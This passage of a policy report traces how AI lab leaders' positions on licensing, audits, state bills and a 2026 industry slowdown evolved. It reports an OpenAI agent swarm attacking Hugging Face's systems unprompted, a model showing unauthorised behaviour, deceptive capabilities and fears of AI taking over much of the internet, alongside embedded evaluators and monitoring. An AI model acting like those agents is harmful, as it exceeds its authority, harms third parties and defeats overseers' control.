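Altman replied that strict rules should apply only to the most capable models, so that start-ups, researchers and open-source projects could carry on. Microsoft likewise said that it wanted to regulate only a small number of models at the frontier, not the "rich ecosystem" of existing ones. The Future of Life Institute defended its proposed pause in much the same way, saying that it covered only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts".

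For most small companies in 2023, this is a good answer to Marcus's worry. A seven-billion-parameter model like Stability's would have been far below any threshold aimed at systems beyond GPT-4. A start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier would have needed a licence, but this would probably have cost little compared with the thousands of chips it also needed, unless the agency was slow or unreasonable. Anthropic's plan offered less protection because it would have made evaluations compulsory for all models, though how much that mattered would have depended on the price of a test.

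The exemption for small firms becomes harder to keep as training gets cheaper. A fixed compute threshold would exempt more and more models like Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, even if they were as dangerous as the ones that needed a licence. Altman expected that the threshold might have to fall for this reason, and Microsoft wanted to replace it with a capability threshold "in short order". Either change could bring smaller developers under the rules. A government probably can't keep the threshold in line with the danger and also promise small firms a permanent exemption.

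Licensing is a bigger problem for open-source developers. Microsoft wanted powerful models to run only in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't control where people run it or take it back, so even a responsible developer could hardly release a model above the threshold openly under Microsoft's plan. Small open-source projects would be safe for a while, but Meta would face a limit on how capable its open models could become. That limit may be justified if the models are dangerous enough, but LeCun was right that licensing could restrict open-source AI.

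High thresholds do nothing about Hawley's worry and might make it worse. An agency that oversees only three or four companies would depend heavily on them for information and expert staff. Microsoft offered to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments decide which models needed a licence. The government would need that help, but accepting it would give Microsoft influence over the rules Microsoft has to follow. Altman saw an advantage in having so few frontier developers because they would be easier to watch, but that is true only if the agency has people who can check what the companies tell it. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that the companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

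So the reply works fairly well for small firms far from the frontier, at least at first, but poorly for open-source developers near it. Protecting the agency from its licensees would take other measures, such as proper funding and auditors the companies do not choose.

### Positions in 2023

A blank cell means that there is no clear statement to report.

| Leader or company | Pause | Audits or testing | Licences | New agency |
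|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | For | For, as a signatory of the letter | | For, as a signatory of the letter |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | For, with reservations | Open or independent evaluation | | Signed the letter's call for regulators, but did not propose one to the Senate |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Against | Internal and external tests before release | For, covering powerful models and data centres | For |
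| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The company welcomed the debate without taking a side | Compulsory tests, some by outsiders | Advance registration of large training runs | |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | | Perhaps by an international body one day | | International bodies, starting with one that assesses research |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Would not commit, and thought it needed governments | | | The company opposed a "Department of A.I." |
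| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Doubted that it was practical | Impact assessments by the companies themselves | Potentially, for some tools | Against at first, then open to one |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Against | | Against regulating research and development | |

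## Did the leaders stand by their positions when rules and a slowdown were proposed?

OpenAI opposed or tried to soften several of the rules that legislators proposed after 2023. In 2025 Altman spoke against requiring government approval for new models, which he had once requested. Anthropic and Elon Musk were more supportive of the rules, though Anthropic had reservations. In September 2026 Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei all backed a slowdown, but not a pause.

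### The European Union's AI Act

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He was worried that the draft would class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", a category with strict duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. On 26 May he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

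In June, Billy Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament adopted that June gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties.

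OpenAI wrote that paper before the pause letter, so it was not reversing anything Altman later told the Senate. The paper is also consistent with his later view that strict rules should apply to future models and lighter ones to products already on sale. His remark in London is harder to reconcile with his testimony, because he had just agreed with Senator Graham that a regulator should be able to put an AI company out of business and was now objecting to a law that might keep OpenAI out of a market.

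The final Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need a licence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI has since published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the code and California's law.

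### Two California bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was close to what several lab leaders had asked for a year earlier. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

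OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its engineers lived, and that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that it had been proposed.

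Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, since Altman had asked Congress, rather than the states, to create an agency. But Congress was not close to passing anything similar, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule. The bill was also milder than Altman's plan, because it would not have required developers to get a licence.

Anthropic first asked legislators to amend the bill by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to act before any harm had happened. This position was weaker than its own 2023 proposal, under which a developer would have to halt deployment if a model failed an evaluation. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

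Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Meta argued it would make developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them, an objection similar to Yann LeCun's complaint about licensing. Musk called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because the bill regulated models by their size and cost and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

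Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Legislators removed a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, although independent auditing was the measure lab leaders had supported most widely in 2023.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, but said it would have preferred a federal standard. OpenAI did not fight this bill as it had fought SB 1047. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

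### Altman's 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Asked about a European-style system of prior approval for AI, he said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a light federal framework, and warned that companies would struggle to comply with fifty sets of state rules.

This was a real change from Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency. He did not renew his request for a licence for the strongest models, though he could reply that he had never wanted approval for every product and that the 2025 question was about a heavy-handed system.

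Altman said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. OpenAI had given other reasons two months earlier, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan. It cited competition with China, asked for relief from state laws, and proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily. In 2023, Altman had cited the risk of losing ground to China as a reason to design an agency well, but by 2025 he was citing it as a reason not to require prior approval.

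The government began to involve itself in releases anyway. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 for security reasons and approve access customer by customer. No statute set out the tests that a model had to pass. The agency Altman proposed would have provided them.

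### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter asking for tighter regulation and the "option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Amodei and some Meta executives signed it, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Altman, who was meeting officials in Washington that week, said he supported pacing, the signatories' term for limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow.

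OpenAI soon had its own reasons to slow down. A swarm of its AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in its safety policy. It described both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

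Altman had told Senator Hawley that OpenAI would one day need to pause, and he stood by that. But the incident exposed a gap in his 2023 plan, which relied heavily on tests before release, because the model behind the attack had not been released. Requiring a licence to deploy the model would not have prevented the attack, but requiring a licence to develop it, with security requirements, might have.

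OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger was serious enough and what to do about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its safety policy after Astra neared the critical threshold. A company may need to revise a policy that has just proved inadequate, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rules are better or just more convenient for the company. The new monitoring that came with the slowdown increased the computation required by about 20%. The slowdown didn't keep Astra from customers for long, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

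That day Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary safety pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Slowing down may therefore have been easier for OpenAI than it sounds, although the shortage does not explain why it would want its rivals to slow down too.

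### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed proposal for a slowdown from the head of a frontier lab. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

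Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. The assessors would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

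Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outsider who can read internal documents and talk to staff can look for what the company left out.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this coordination would need government help to be legal. The third step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. He thought the easiest part would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He expected shared testing before release to be harder, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement to be harder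 still.

The other leaders responded within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, by then Alphabet's chief scientist, thought the direction was correct but said the details needed work. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, although Berkowitz wrote that he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

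Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Days earlier, Lehane had written that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment and incident reporting, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This moved OpenAI back towards what Altman had wanted in 2023, though without a licensing requirement.

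### Pacing compared with the pause

Amodei and Altman both insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work takes time and money.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Amodei's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Labs stop training models stronger than GPT-4 | Training continues, but companies take adequate time to make each model safe |
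| Trigger | The release of GPT-4 and a general fear of what would follow | AI speeding up AI research, and an actual attack by AI agents |
| Duration | At least six months | No fixed period, though Amodei hoped to gain a year or two |
| Verification | Required, but FLI gave no method | Embedded evaluators |
| Who decides | All the labs together, or governments if the labs fail to act | Each company at first, then companies with democratic governments, then an international agreement |

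Amodei's plan is clearly better on verification but vaguer about what the evaluators should verify. Someone with access to a lab's computers could check whether the lab had started a training run above a stated size, but the plan gives no figure for "adequate time". OpenAI's founders had the same difficulty with their 2023 growth limit.

Amodei also argued that a slowdown made "little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could learn from models that showed this dangerous behaviour.

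This is a good argument about research on the models themselves, but it is much weaker against the rest of the letter. FLI also wanted time to set up regulators, train auditors and write shared protocols, none of which required a model that could run a cyberattack. In September 2026, Amodei was asking for common standards that the labs still did not have.

### The objections

The most serious objection to a slowdown concerns China. Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to preserve that lead while it sought an agreement. He also thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

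By his own reasoning, his second step can gain the extra year or two he hoped for only if the lead is at least that long or China slows down too. If the lead is only months, the step can gain only months. Altman put less weight on the race than he had in 2025, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

David Sacks, a former Trump official, questioned the leaders' motives. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This was a fair test. Anthropic had already committed itself to evaluators, and OpenAI had slowed some of its training a month earlier, but neither had accepted a limit on its own rate of progress that an outsider could check.

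Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News listed President Trump's resistance among the main obstacles to one. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that included internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Meta was one of the six. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump and Zuckerberg had accepted outside checks but not a slower pace. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

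Antitrust law was another problem, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement. The suit supports Amodei's view that coordination needs government help. It is less of a problem for Altman's point that each company can improve its own safety without permission.

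### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic quickly kept its promise on evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

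In its first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible concern for a company trying to slow the field down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

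In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR had read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's statement was accurate but more reassuring than the figures, which is the kind of problem Amodei had said evaluators were for.

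OpenAI's clearest action was to delay GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In 2023 Altman had preferred this kind of safety standard to a pause. OpenAI itself set the standard and judged whether the model met it. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

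It is harder to find a named team behind Altman's promise of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the company's own controls. These include sealed environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards once customers have it. No section of the document is devoted to outside evaluators.

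Both companies had also become more specific about rules. In January 2026, Anthropic still held that regulation should start with transparency laws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wanted federal legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

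Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. His position on liability is closer to Altman's 2023 view than to the strict liability in FLI's policy brief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei about the states and liability. But he thought that even the best safety practice at Anthropic was "woefully inadequate", and that the company encouraged others to race by staying in the race itself.

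Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal at about the same time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They wanted labs to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. As part of a common measure of progress, OpenAI offered to publish its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity begins to supply the unit missing from the founders' 2023 growth limit, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be or what a lab would have to do to pass it.
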